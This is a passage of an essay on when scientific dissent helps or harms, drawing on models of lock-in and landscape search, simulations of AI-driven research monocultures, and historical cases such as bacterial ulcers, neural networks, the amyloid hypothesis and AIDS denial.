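They proposed that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful when four conditions all hold: (1) wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences, (2) the dissenting research violates established standards, (3) the violation protects producers from unnecessary regulation at the expense of protecting the public from harm, and (4) the risks of unnecessary regulation and of public harm fall largely on different people. Tobacco research that hid unfavourable results seems to meet all four, while an honest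 attempt to revive an abandoned method would normally fail the second.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann (*The Fight Against Doubt*, 2018) think criteria of this sort fail. Critics with bad motives may still make a good point, and outsiders can rarely be sure of anyone's motives. Scientists disagree about which standards matter and whether a given study has broken them. People also disagree about which consequences are severe, because that depends on value judgements. The two philosophers fear that a campaign against bad dissent would also discourage useful critics, and would rather scientists and institutions worked on deserving the public's trust.

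*Below the Surface* (2026), a paper about attacks on science, also concludes that it is often impossible to draw a hard boundary between legitimate and malicious doubts. The people who draw the boundary usually belong to the majority. Its members sit on most of the committees, and the established standards are largely theirs. They can favour their own side without acting in bad faith. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) notes that scientists can't easily check, independently of their own evidence, whether their measures of quality track actual quality. It recommends that science tolerate disagreement and protect minority approaches if theories are hard to evaluate reliably.

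Biddle and Leuschner's conditions seem reasonable for a field with clear standards and an industry on one side of the argument. They are much harder to apply where researchers don't yet agree on what counts as good work, since a majority could treat any unfamiliar method as a violation. It would be safer to judge conduct that people on either side can check, such as whether someone publishes all their results, shares the data and corrects errors. Both tobacco tactics depended on leaving results out, and a rule against leaving them out would apply equally to the majority.

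### What marginalising and exclusion do

The effects of shutting dissenters out depend on whether their evidence is sound and whether they produce more of it. For people who only repeat objections, "sound" in the table means they describe the existing evidence fairly, and "biased" means they pick the parts that suit them.

| What dissenters contribute | Marginalising them | Excluding them | Basis |
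|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, new data | Agreement takes longer; accuracy stays about the same if some trust remains | The majority is slower to find the truth and finds it less often | Models by Wu and by O'Connor and Weatherall, treating exclusion as a trust weight of zero |
| Sound objections, no new data | Saves time if colleagues have already answered the objections | Saves slightly more time, but others with doubts lose an ally and mistakes may go unnoticed | Inference, partly from experiments on conformity and group discussion |
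| Biased, new data | Improves accuracy if colleagues identify the bias correctly; effect on speed unclear | Similar gain, but a mistaken judgement is harder to reverse | Holman and Bruner's model for marginalising; inference for exclusion |
| Biased objections, no new data | Saves time and makes double counting less likely | Adds little within the field and doesn't stop appeals to the public | Model by Weatherall and colleagues for the harm to outsiders; inference for both remedies |

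The majority has the most to gain from marginalising dissenters with biased data and the most to lose from excluding those with sound data. These are the two groups it is most likely to confuse, because both report results it doesn't expect.

People who only repeat objections are easier to deal with. Colleagues can answer an objection once, in public, and refer to that answer when it comes up again, which saves most of the time that exclusion would save. Asch's experiments and those on group discussion suggest that even mistaken dissenters can help others to speak up or think harder, though the tenth repetition probably helps less than the first. When governments act on the objections and people die, as happened with the denial that HIV causes AIDS, the harm occurs mostly outside the field, and keeping the deniers out of conferences won't prevent it.

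Excluding dissenters can do more damage than giving their evidence no weight. In Wu's model, the people the dominant group ignores can still run experiments and still read everyone else's work. Dissenters who lose their jobs and grants may have to stop testing the unpopular approach, and then nobody produces evidence about it.

If dissenters can afford to continue, they may set up their own meetings and journals and pay less attention to the majority. Wu notes that a small group cut off from the majority's evidence may learn worse. Both groups are also smaller than the original community, which raises their risk of lock-in.

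The excluded group may also stop reporting what it finds. In Wu's simulations of groups that withhold results, a group learned best when it read everyone else's results but kept its own private, and worst when other groups did this to it. Groups whose results the majority discounted also did better by not sharing them. If the majority later wanted to know what the dissenters had learned, it might therefore find little published.

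After a split, the majority is less able than the excluded researchers to discover that it is wrong about B, because it has stopped testing B and no longer hears from the only people who do. If the excluded researchers are wrong, they will eventually find out from their own results, provided they test B honestly. In Wu's model, even a low trust weight prevented a permanent split.

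## Searching among many possible approaches

The agents in the bandit model know their options from the start and only have to learn which is better. That assumption fits doctors comparing two drugs, but it fits a pre-paradigmatic field less well because researchers may not have thought of the best approach yet. Interpretability researchers, for example, could not choose to separate superposed patterns until someone had proposed superposition.

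The decisions that make up an approach also depend on one another. An interpretability team has to decide what to look for inside a network, which tool to use and how to check its findings. A tool that separates overlapping patterns is of little use to a team that expects each neuron to have one function. The team therefore can't find the best approach by judging each decision separately, and when a project fails, it may be hard to tell which decision was wrong.

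### Peaks that are hard to leave

Modellers often represent this kind of search with an NK landscape, which Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin devised in 1987 to study how genes work together. An approach consists of N yes-or-no decisions, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Each decision contributes a number between 0 and 1, which the modeller draws at random for each way of setting that decision and K others. The approach's score is the average of the N contributions. Agents usually search by changing one decision at a time and keeping the change if their score rises.

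Here is a small landscape with invented numbers. N is 3 and K is 2, so every contribution depends on all three decisions.

| Approach | First decision's contribution | Second decision's contribution | Third decision's contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 001 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 011 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
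| 101 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 110 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

A community working on approach 000 scores 0.60. Changing any one decision lowers the score to 0.50 or 0.40, so 000 is a local peak. Changing two decisions at once doesn't help either. Only a team that changes all three together will discover that 111 scores 0.90.

K determines how many such traps there are. If K is 0, a team can settle each decision separately, and there is only one peak. If K is N − 1, as in the example, changing one decision redraws every contribution, so the scores of similar approaches are unrelated. Each approach then has a 1/(N + 1) chance of beating all N of its neighbours and being a peak. The average number of peaks is therefore 2ᴺ/(N + 1), which is two when N is 3 and about 50,000 when N is 20. Most studies use values of K in between, where similar approaches tend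 to have similar scores but a very good one may be reachable from only a few starting points.

Agents in these models usually learn an approach's exact score as soon as they try it. A community can therefore get stuck without the unlucky results that cause lock-in in the bandit model.

### Copying the best colleague

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a network of agents searching an NK landscape. Each agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change of its own. Well-connected networks improved faster at first but ended with lower scores than sparser ones, because their agents soon all copied the same approach, while agents in sparser networks had time to explore several.

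Restricting communication is one remedy, but Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, found another that doesn't require changing the network. Wu simulated pairs of communities, each with 100 agents, with the same landscape, links and starting approaches. Agents in one community copied the best approach among their neighbours, while those in the other copied a randomly chosen neighbour who was doing better than they were. Agents copied once every one to five rounds, depending on the simulation, and tried single changes to their approaches in between.

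The community whose agents copied the best performer scored higher at first and agreed sooner. The community whose agents copied anyone doing better than themselves ended with a higher score in more than 74% of the settings Wu tried, including every setting where agents didn't copy each round. Adding links between agents considerably reduced the final scores of those who copied the best performer, but had little effect on those who copied anyone better.

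Wu uses a simple case to explain why copying every round can spoil the advantage. There are five approaches, A to E, ordered from worst to best. Agents begin with A, B or C. Small changes to B lead to D, and small changes to C lead to E. Agents who copy only the best performer all gather at C and eventually find E. Agents who copy anyone doing better than they are split between B and C, and if those at B find D first, everyone may move there before anyone discovers E. Waiting longer between rounds of copying gives both groups time to improve their approaches. A community that keeps several approaches but never gives people time to improve them may therefore get little from the variety.

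Copying anyone better maintains variety without moving anyone to a worse approach, but it still puts the individuals who do it at a disadvantage. In a mixed community where 40% of agents followed this rule and the rest copied the best, everyone ended with the same approach, but those who copied the best had higher scores along the way, free-riding on the variety that the others maintained. Wu suggests that funders could set aside some money for exploratory work, and that communities could benefit from people who try strange ideas for fun.

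### Discoveries that have to meet

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested the effect of connections in groups of people. They put 144 students into 24 groups of six and gave each student 72 trials to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. A remedy combined three ingredients, and students had six to choose from at first. Two of the 56 possible combinations unlocked a new ingredient, each starting a separate line of improvements, A or B. Students needed the third ingredient from both lines to get beyond the third step on either.

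In half the groups, students saw everyone's results after every trial. In the other half, they worked in three pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 trials. Then individuals briefly visited other pairs.

The fully connected groups did better at first, but none of the 12 found both ingredients they needed. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both, and all seven then combined them. If the connections had made no difference, the chance of all seven successes falling in the partly connected groups would be about 0.2%.

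In almost 70% of cases, students adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. The fully connected groups therefore all followed whichever line got ahead, and they produced their best remedy after an average of only 35 trials. By then, starting on the other line would have meant much lower scores for a while.

Mason and Watts found that well-connected groups did better on a difficult search. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference between that result and their own to the task. Mason and Watts's volunteers searched a map where they could jump to any point, so one lucky guess could move a group from a low peak to a higher one. Derex and Boyd's students in Montpellier could reach later ingredients only through earlier ones. A research approach that needs years of groundwork seems closer to the Montpellier task.

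Derex and Boyd designed their task so that the best remedies required both lines, so the experiment can't show how often real problems are like this. But it does show that keeping people apart is an unreliable way to get variety. Three of the partly connected groups failed because all three pairs had followed the same line, which is about the number of groups one would expect if each pair chose at random. Two more failed after pairs on different lines met and all adopted the more advanced one. A group with one person determined to stay on the neglected line would have depended less on luck. Derex and Boyd also warn that small isolated groups are more likely to lose knowledge outside the laboratory, so an intermediate level of connection is probably best.

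### The same advice for everyone

An AI tool that gives every team the same advice could have much the same effect as copying the best colleague. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated communities of 100 research teams on landscapes with 20 decisions. The AI could advise on ten of these, which might include how to analyse data or screen chemicals, but not on the other ten, which might include how to run a clinical trial. In each round a team copied a colleague, consulted the AI or tried a change within its own expertise.

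The simplest version of the AI looked up the team with the highest score and recommended that team's choices on the ten decisions. Other teams adopted the advice if it raised their own scores. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how separable the problem was, meaning how far each half could be solved independently of the other. With K at 9, each decision's contribution depends on ten decisions, including itself. In a problem that is 80% separable, eight of those ten are in the same half.

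When problems were at least 80% separable, light or moderate use of the AI led to better final approaches than having no AI. At 70% or less, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use made the final approaches worse. The leading team's data analysis might suit only that team's clinical trial, and every round another team spent considering unsuitable advice was one it could have spent exploring.

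This AI reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average, measured by how many decisions teams differed on over the course of a simulation. The loss wasn't always harmful, because on highly separable problems it came partly from teams agreeing on a good approach. Teams that could change only five of the 20 decisions without help kept a small benefit from the AI, but for more capable teams, which could change 15, early gains often turned into losses.

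Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two ways of making the advice more varied. In the first, the AI recommended the choices of a team picked at random from the top 10%. On fully separable problems, this preserved the benefits even when teams used the AI heavily. On less separable problems it didn't help, because the advice varied between teams but still didn't fit what they were doing.

In the second, the AI recommended the one change that would most improve each team's approach. This raised final scores under a much wider range of conditions, and light use preserved variety or slightly increased it. A further test suggests that suiting the advice to the team mattered more than keeping the change small. An AI that copied all ten decisions from another team, choosing the team whose decisions best suited the recipient, also did much better than the original.

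These results probably overstate how well tailored advice would work in practice, because the simulated AI bases its recommendations on the exact effect of each change. However, the advice became only slightly worse when the AI had a chance of recommending a random change. The results probably also understate the harm from bad advice. A simulated team immediately recognises a suggestion that won't help, but real researchers, as Fazelpour and colleagues note, may be least able to judge advice on the subjects where they most want it. For alignment researchers who rely on AI agents, the decisions may also be hard to separate, because which experiment is worth running depends on what they expect future systems to be like.

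### When success is hard to judge

The simulations in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* make theories difficult to judge. Between 20 and 200 scientists carry out a total of 2,500 experiments in a world that mixes regular patterns with noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that tries to predict the results. Scientists can replace parts of their theory with parts of a colleague's, and the 2,301 simulations vary how strongly they prefer to copy colleagues whose theories seem successful. A theory's apparent success is how well it fits the data already collected, while its actual success is how well it predicts new observations in the area its community studies.

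The simulated scientists overrated their theories even when they never copied anyone, and they overrated them more in complicated worlds. A stronger preference for copying success slightly raised the theories' apparent quality (a correlation of 0.17) and left their average actual quality almost unchanged (−0.05). Its effects were larger at the extremes, where the worst quarter of theories improved (0.36) and the best quarter got considerably worse (−0.57).

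The best theories seem to have declined because scientists who copied success explored fewer alternatives, and because some of what they copied fitted the existing data well only by capturing noise. Better judgement didn't solve the problem. Among communities with a strong preference for copying success, even those best at recognising good theories had a median error of 87.5 for their top quarter, compared with 67.7 in communities with no such preference.

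The study also used an optimisation program to find the habits that would make theories look as successful as possible. The program settled on the most flexible theories available, which are also the most likely to fit noise, and a strong preference for copying success. Compared with communities given random settings, those produced near the end of the search ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for actual success.

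In each simulation, all the scientists had the same preference for copying success, so the results don't show how much a few who ignored success would help. How much harm copying does also depends on what a field needs. If one excellent theory is enough, losing the best ones is a serious problem, but if the main aim is to avoid bad ones, copying success may be worthwhile. Alignment research seems to need both. Finding a method that works on much more capable systems depends on the best idea anybody has, while preventing failures in today's systems depends more on rejecting bad methods.

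### Holding rival theories side by side

Researchers may not notice that a theory is failing until they have another to compare it with. For this reason, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that scientists should keep developing rivals to accepted theories. Hallgren and colleagues gave their simulated agents two rival theories of burning, phlogiston and oxygen, and each agent kept separate predictions for both.

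In one experiment, 24 agents who could all communicate with one another first saw burning substances lose weight, which favours phlogiston. After 80 rounds the substances began to gain weight, which favours oxygen. Four agents continued to observe everything, but the other 20 now received only very weak evidence about weight and gas, so they could learn little about the change for themselves.

When agents told one another which theory they favoured, the 20 poorly informed agents became almost certain of the oxygen theory by the end of the simulation. When agents shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, the poorly informed ones moved towards oxygen more slowly than if nobody had communicated. They switched fastest when agents shared both.

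A likely reason is that the well-informed agents adjusted both theories' predictions to the new evidence. They passed on phlogiston predictions that now fit the new observations better, so their colleagues had less reason to abandon the old theory. The colleagues' predictions did become slightly more accurate, which is consistent with this explanation. Something similar could happen in a field whose members adjust an accepted theory after each result that doesn't fit it and pass on only the adjustments.

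In Hallgren and colleagues' simulations, every agent had both theories available from the start and could neither invent new theories nor choose its experiments. They acknowledge that they therefore didn't test whether it helps to keep a theory that most agents currently disfavour. The simulations show how a community can switch to a rival theory it already has, but in a real field somebody would first have to think of the rival and keep it under consideration.

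### Useful work from mistaken dissenters

In the bandit model, a dissenter is most useful when the disfavoured approach is better. On a landscape with many peaks, a dissenter can help even when the majority is right that the dissenter's approach is worse.

Suppose everyone in the small example above works on 000 except one dissenter, who works on 110. The dissenter scores 0.50 and the majority scores 0.60, so the majority is right to prefer its own approach. But the dissenter can reach 111, which scores 0.90, by changing only one decision, while members of the majority would have to change three at once.

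The dissenter has to stay on 110 long enough to find that change. Suppose that in each round the dissenter either copies the majority or changes one decision at random and keeps any improvement. If the chance of copying is 10% per round, the dissenter has a 75% chance of finding 111 before copying the majority. If the chance of copying is 50%, that falls to 25%. Other agents are unlikely to search from 110, because agents in these models copy only approaches that score higher than their own. Once the dissenter reaches 111, everyone has a reason to follow. Wu notes that even agents who move around the landscape without regard to quality can create useful variety.

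Colleagues may also be able to use part of a dissenter's work without adopting the rest. For Derex and Boyd's students, the third ingredient on the second line was worth far more when combined with the third ingredient on the first. Similarly, an unsuccessful research programme could produce a tool or concept that another programme later needs.

Not every mistaken dissenter is useful in this way. Someone working on 001 would also score 0.50, but the only single change that improves 001 leads back to the majority's approach. 001 differs from that approach on just one decision, so any member of the majority could have tried it. A funder who looked only at scores couldn't tell the two dissenters apart. How far each differs from the majority is a better clue, although in a larger landscape many distant approaches don't lead to anything better either.

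## What the history of science shows

Historians know how some scientific disputes ended, so they can check whether the models' mechanisms ever operated in a real community. Four disputes come up often in arguments about dissent. Dissenters were right about stomach ulcers and neural networks and wrong about AIDS, and the dispute over Alzheimer's disease is unresolved.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

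Peptic ulcers are sores in the stomach or in the duodenum, the part of the gut just below it. In the usual telling, doctors in the early twentieth century had two rival explanations, stomach acid and bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and reported no bacteria. Researchers gave up on bacteria and focused on acid for the next three decades. Palmer had used a stain that shows tissue structure well but spiral bacteria badly. Zollman told the story this way in 2010 as a real case of lock-in, in which each doctor responded sensibly to the evidence but the profession went wrong because they had all seen the same misleading study.

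John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, went on treating ulcers as an infection. In 1958 he took antibiotics for his own bleeding ulcer and recovered. Berche (2021), in *John Lykoudis, un pionnier oublié de la découverte de l'origine infectieuse*, recounts that Lykoudis patented a mixture of antibiotics and antiseptics and had treated nearly 30,000 patients by his death in 1980. The Greek authorities would not approve the mixture, drug companies would not sell it, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. Science-Based Medicine's *The case of John Lykoudis revisited* grants that he may well have been right.

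Lykoudis's colleagues still had some reason to doubt him. He ran no controlled trials and had trouble following patients for long, which mattered because ulcers often heal and then return. In a later American trial, 95% of the patients whose ulcers had healed on an acid-reducing drug alone relapsed. A doctor who saw only the healing would have thought that drug a success too. Lykoudis had plenty of data, but no one could tell from them whether his treatment worked better than the standard one.

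Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, describes how the idea returned. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach biopsy during routine work. He was not following up earlier sightings. Barry Marshall, a trainee new to gastroenterology, joined him in 1981. They examined 100 patients, and all 13 who had duodenal ulcers carried the bacterium. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's submission to its 1983 meeting, though it accepted 59 of the 67 it received. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist, heard Marshall speak that year and thought, "This guy is a madman," but later became a leading researcher on the bacterium. According to Berche, specialists in a similar family of bacteria were more open-minded than gastroenterologists, and some of them replicated the observations.

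Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. This showed that the bacteria could cause disease, but not that they caused ulcers. Treatment trials persuaded most doctors that they did. In a trial by Marshall, Warren and colleagues, 84% of patients who still had the bacteria relapsed within a year, compared with 21% of those who no longer had them. Critics objected that the bismuth in the treatment might have healed the ulcers other than by killing the bacteria, so an Austrian team ran a trial without it. Ulcers came back in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and in 2% of those who also took antibiotics. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcers.

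### What Palmer's study changed

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether anyone was still working on bacteria before Palmer. They collected English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and searched the text of 162. Of these, 145 mentioned acid, but only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those four merely listed bacteria among other factors. Researchers had already abandoned the idea, so Palmer can't have persuaded them to do so, though he may have discouraged them from going back to it.

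Radomski and colleagues find several other reasons for the decline. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not repeat their results. One early researcher, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in places such as the teeth and tonsils and recommended removing it surgically, which was dangerous and impractical. From the 1940s, surgeons could reduce stomach acid by cutting a nerve, and the operation worked well enough to make acid look like the cause. Other doctors blamed stress, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Many thought several causes acted together, so unlike the agents in a bandit model, they were not choosing between two options.

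Philosophers also disagree about whether doctors communicated too much or too little. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that one kind of stain was unsuitable. Palmer later cited their paper but used that kind of stain anyway. Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s and that doctors communicated too little, whereas Zollman thinks they communicated too much.

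Radomski and colleagues doubt that philosophers will easily find a better example. It would have to show a community dropping the better theory because misleading results had spread widely, not because of dogmatism or bias. They argue that communities usually split in such cases instead of abandoning a theory, and that a result that reaches everyone also reaches the people most likely to spot its flaws.

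The search covered one database and one language, and because software had indexed over 40% of the papers, the search may have missed some. Even so, its results undermine the best-known evidence that too much communication has misled real scientists. They do less to undermine the idea of lock-in, because doctors did stop testing a good hypothesis and collected little new evidence about it for decades. Doctors seem to have stopped partly because particular versions of the hypothesis had failed. Each approach in the bandit model has a single success rate, but "bacteria cause ulcers" covered many claims about different bacteria, and the failure of a few wrong ones helped to discredit the rest.

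Persistent dissent played almost no part in the recovery. Lykoudis did not produce evidence that others could build on, and Warren found the bacteria by chance. Researchers already knew of a suitable stain in 1940, so a few people who kept looking might have identified the bacterium much sooner.

### Neural networks after 1969

A neural network learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable connections. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that such networks can't learn some simple tasks. The best-known limitation is that a single unit can't detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ, where each input x is 0 or 1. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ is at least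 0. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ. Since θ is at least 0, their sum is also greater than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

A network with another layer can do this task, but nobody then had a good way to train one, and Minsky and Papert guessed that extending their analysis to such networks would be sterile. In a 1996 history, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran gave their book a smaller role than it has in the popular account, in which it killed the field. Several leading groups had already moved away from neural networks during the 1960s, partly because they couldn't train multilayer ones. American military funding had gone largely to symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. On this account, the book helped to justify a decision that many people had already made, much as Palmer's study may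 have done for ulcers.

Some researchers carried on, among them Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Many worked in psychology, neuroscience or engineering, where they depended less on the approval of AI researchers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train multilayer networks to form useful internal representations. Interest revived, then faded again in the 1990s. It returned in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest with a network whose error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

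This looks like a near lock-in, with dissenters in other departments keeping the better approach alive. Duede and Evans (2024) write in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that early successes with symbolic methods did crowd out interest in and funding for neural networks, but that slow computers and scarce data also made symbolic methods the more workable choice at the time.

The bandit model leaves this out because its success rates never change. Suppose A succeeds 50% of the time, and B succeeds 45% of the time today but will succeed 60% of the time in twenty years. A community that drops B today is right to do so, but it won't notice the improvement unless somebody tries B again. Checking doesn't need many people. On average, about 130 attempts would be enough to move someone from 95% confidence that B's rate is still 45% to 95% confidence that it is now 60%. The people who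 persisted with neural networks also helped develop them. Fukushima's 1980 network, for instance, was a forerunner of the design that won in 2012.

### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

In Alzheimer's disease, clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid build up in the brain. John Hardy and Gerald Higgins argued in 1992 that this build-up starts the disease. Their amyloid hypothesis guided much of the search for a treatment, but one drug after another failed. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in *STAT* on interviews with more than two dozen scientists who favoured other explanations. They said that believers in the hypothesis had for decades influenced which studies the best journals published and who received grants, tenure and invitations to speak.

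Defenders reply that the amyloid hypothesis attracted money because it had the best evidence. Rare mutations that increase production of amyloid, or of its stickier forms, cause Alzheimer's unusually early. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and most develop amyloid clumps by middle age. In 2012 researchers studying Icelanders found a variant of the same gene that reduces amyloid production and protects against the disease.

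Recent trials support part of each side's case. In one trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received either a placebo or lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid. After 18 months, patients on the drug had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, and those on the placebo by 1.66. The decline was 27% smaller on the drug, equivalent to a delay of about five months if people decline at a steady rate. About one in eight patients on the drug had brain swelling, usually without symptoms. In 2023, a trial of a similar drug, donanemab, also found a modest benefit. Amyloid therefore seems to play some part in the disease, but removing it at this stage does not prevent most of the decline.

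Rival approaches to Alzheimer's haven't clearly done better. Several antibodies against tau, another protein that accumulates in the disease, failed in trials. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk reported that the diabetes drug semaglutide had not slowed the disease in two large trials. These failures don't refute the complaint about funding, because a rival approach that received more money in the 1990s might have led to a better drug by now, and no trial can test that.

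If the complaint is right, the majority marginalised its rivals without shutting them down. The rivals kept producing evidence, and they had more opportunities as US government spending on Alzheimer's research rose from under $1 billion a year in the early 2010s to over $3 billion a decade later. By then, most drugs in trials had targets other than amyloid.

The majority was also stubborn about its own approach. Researchers who always work on whatever looks best might well have dropped amyloid after so many failed trials, and they would never have learned that removing it has some effect. In Zollman's models, stubborn researchers help by keeping a second approach going. In the amyloid case, many of the stubborn researchers belonged to the majority. Their persistence produced useful evidence, but it also used money that others wanted.

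### AIDS denial

From 1987 Peter Duesberg, an eminent molecular biologist at Berkeley, argued that HIV is harmless and that AIDS has other causes, chiefly recreational drugs and later the drugs used against HIV. Other scientists tested his claims. For example, Duesberg attributed AIDS in people with haemophilia to the clotting factor they injected, and in 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues checked this against British records. Patients with severe haemophilia needed clotting factor whether or not they had HIV, but the annual death rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 among those without HIV, while it had reached 81 per 1,000 by the early 1990s among those with it.

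Evidence like this convinced most scientists, and from 1996 combinations of antiretroviral drugs greatly reduced deaths. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, remained unconvinced. In 2000 he appointed an advisory panel that included Duesberg and had a far higher proportion of deniers than the scientific community did. More than 5,000 scientists signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS, but the government still delayed antiretroviral treatment, including a cheap drug that reduces transmission from mothers to babies. Campaigners won a court order for that drug in 2002, and the cabinet approved a national treatment programme in 2003.

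In 2008, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues compared the number of people South Africa treated between 2000 and 2005 with the number it could reasonably have treated, using neighbouring countries as a guide. They concluded that more than 330,000 people died and 35,000 babies were born with HIV because of the delay, a loss of at least 3.8 million years of life. The economist Nicoli Nattrass used another method and estimated about 340,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both estimates depend on how quickly the government could have expanded treatment, but the toll would be terrible even if they were several times too high.

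AIDS researchers tested the dissenting hypothesis and rejected it for good reasons, so they had not locked in an error. The harm came from a government that gave a few dissenters at least as much weight as thousands of other scientists. Its position resembled that of policy makers in the propaganda models, except that Duesberg appears to have believed what he said.

### Why famous cases mislead

We can't tell from such cases how often dissenters are right, because people mostly remember the ones who were. Ignaz Semmelweis is famous for telling doctors to wash their hands, but most nineteenth-century doctors with unpopular and useless ideas have been forgotten. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 dissenters are right, and that historians write about 80% of those but only 1% of the others. Their books will cover 16 dissenters who were right and about 10 who were wrong. A reader would conclude that dissenters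 are right about 60% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. Dissenters who are remembered despite being wrong are also likely to have caused unusual harm, as Duesberg did.

Another approach is to count how many accepted theories turned out to be wrong. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a rough count in *How Common Are Science Failures?*, on Slate Star Codex. He looked for fundamental theories since 1900 that a field had stubbornly defended when a better alternative was well known, and found three: psychoanalysis, behaviourism, and Lysenko's theory of heredity in the Soviet Union. If about fifty important fields have each had room for five fundamental theories, that is 3 failures in 250, or 1.2%. Alexander then added three failures he suspected but could not prove, and three more he might have missed, to reach 3.6%.

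The denominator and at least a third of the final numerator are guesses. The method would also miss most cases of lock-in, because Alexander counts a failure only if a large group, mostly outside the scientific establishment, was pushing the correct theory. For example, hardly anyone was pushing the bacterial explanation of ulcers in 1950. The failure rate of accepted theories also differs from the success rate of dissenters. If each accepted theory had ten mutually contradictory groups of critics, and 3.6% of the theories were wrong, at most about 0.4% of the groups could be right.

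### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by selecting cases without regard to who turned out to be right. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. The study matched 3,076 small subfields in which these stars had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars had not died, and compared how many papers came out in each set before and after the death. Because a death usually has nothing to do with how a subfield is developing, the difference is probably an effect of losing the star.

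Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, an increase small enough to be chance. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before and who drew mainly on ideas from outside it.

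The stars had rarely been in a position to block outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. After a star died, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and by only 4% in the others. They did not rise where several of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels, although there were few such subfields and the estimate is imprecise.

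This is good evidence that deference can keep people and ideas out of a field, but it does not show that the stars were wrong. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions, and their papers generally didn't overturn what its researchers believed. They also didn't publish more in total, so they were giving up work elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

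More recent studies use citations to measure how far a paper breaks with earlier work. Their "disruption index" is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it was based on. In 2026 Cui and colleagues reported that, among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of producing a highly disruptive paper fell sharply with career age. *Synergy, not size* (2025) found that papers with a highly cited author were slightly less disruptive than others, while those with an author known for disruptive work were slightly more so. Both results fit with established scientists holding back new ideas. But *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects that the index does not capture whether a paper overturned anything, and that the first result shows only that younger and older scientists cite differently. Until somebody resolves that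 objection, the evidence from star deaths is much stronger.

### Communities with a few dominant authors

A few dominant researchers might also make a community more likely to believe something false. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) took 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene and compared them with results from a large programme of automated experiments, which had not passed through the same authors and journals. The claims and the experiments agreed on the direction of the effect 55.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected by chance.

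To test whether a community's structure was related to replication, the researchers examined 2,493 claims that were supported by several papers and involved effects that were consistent across the automated experiments. For each claim, they measured how far a few authors dominated the papers about it. The odds of replication for claims from the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those for claims from the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have a 52% chance. Claims also replicated more often when the papers had no authors in common and used different methods.

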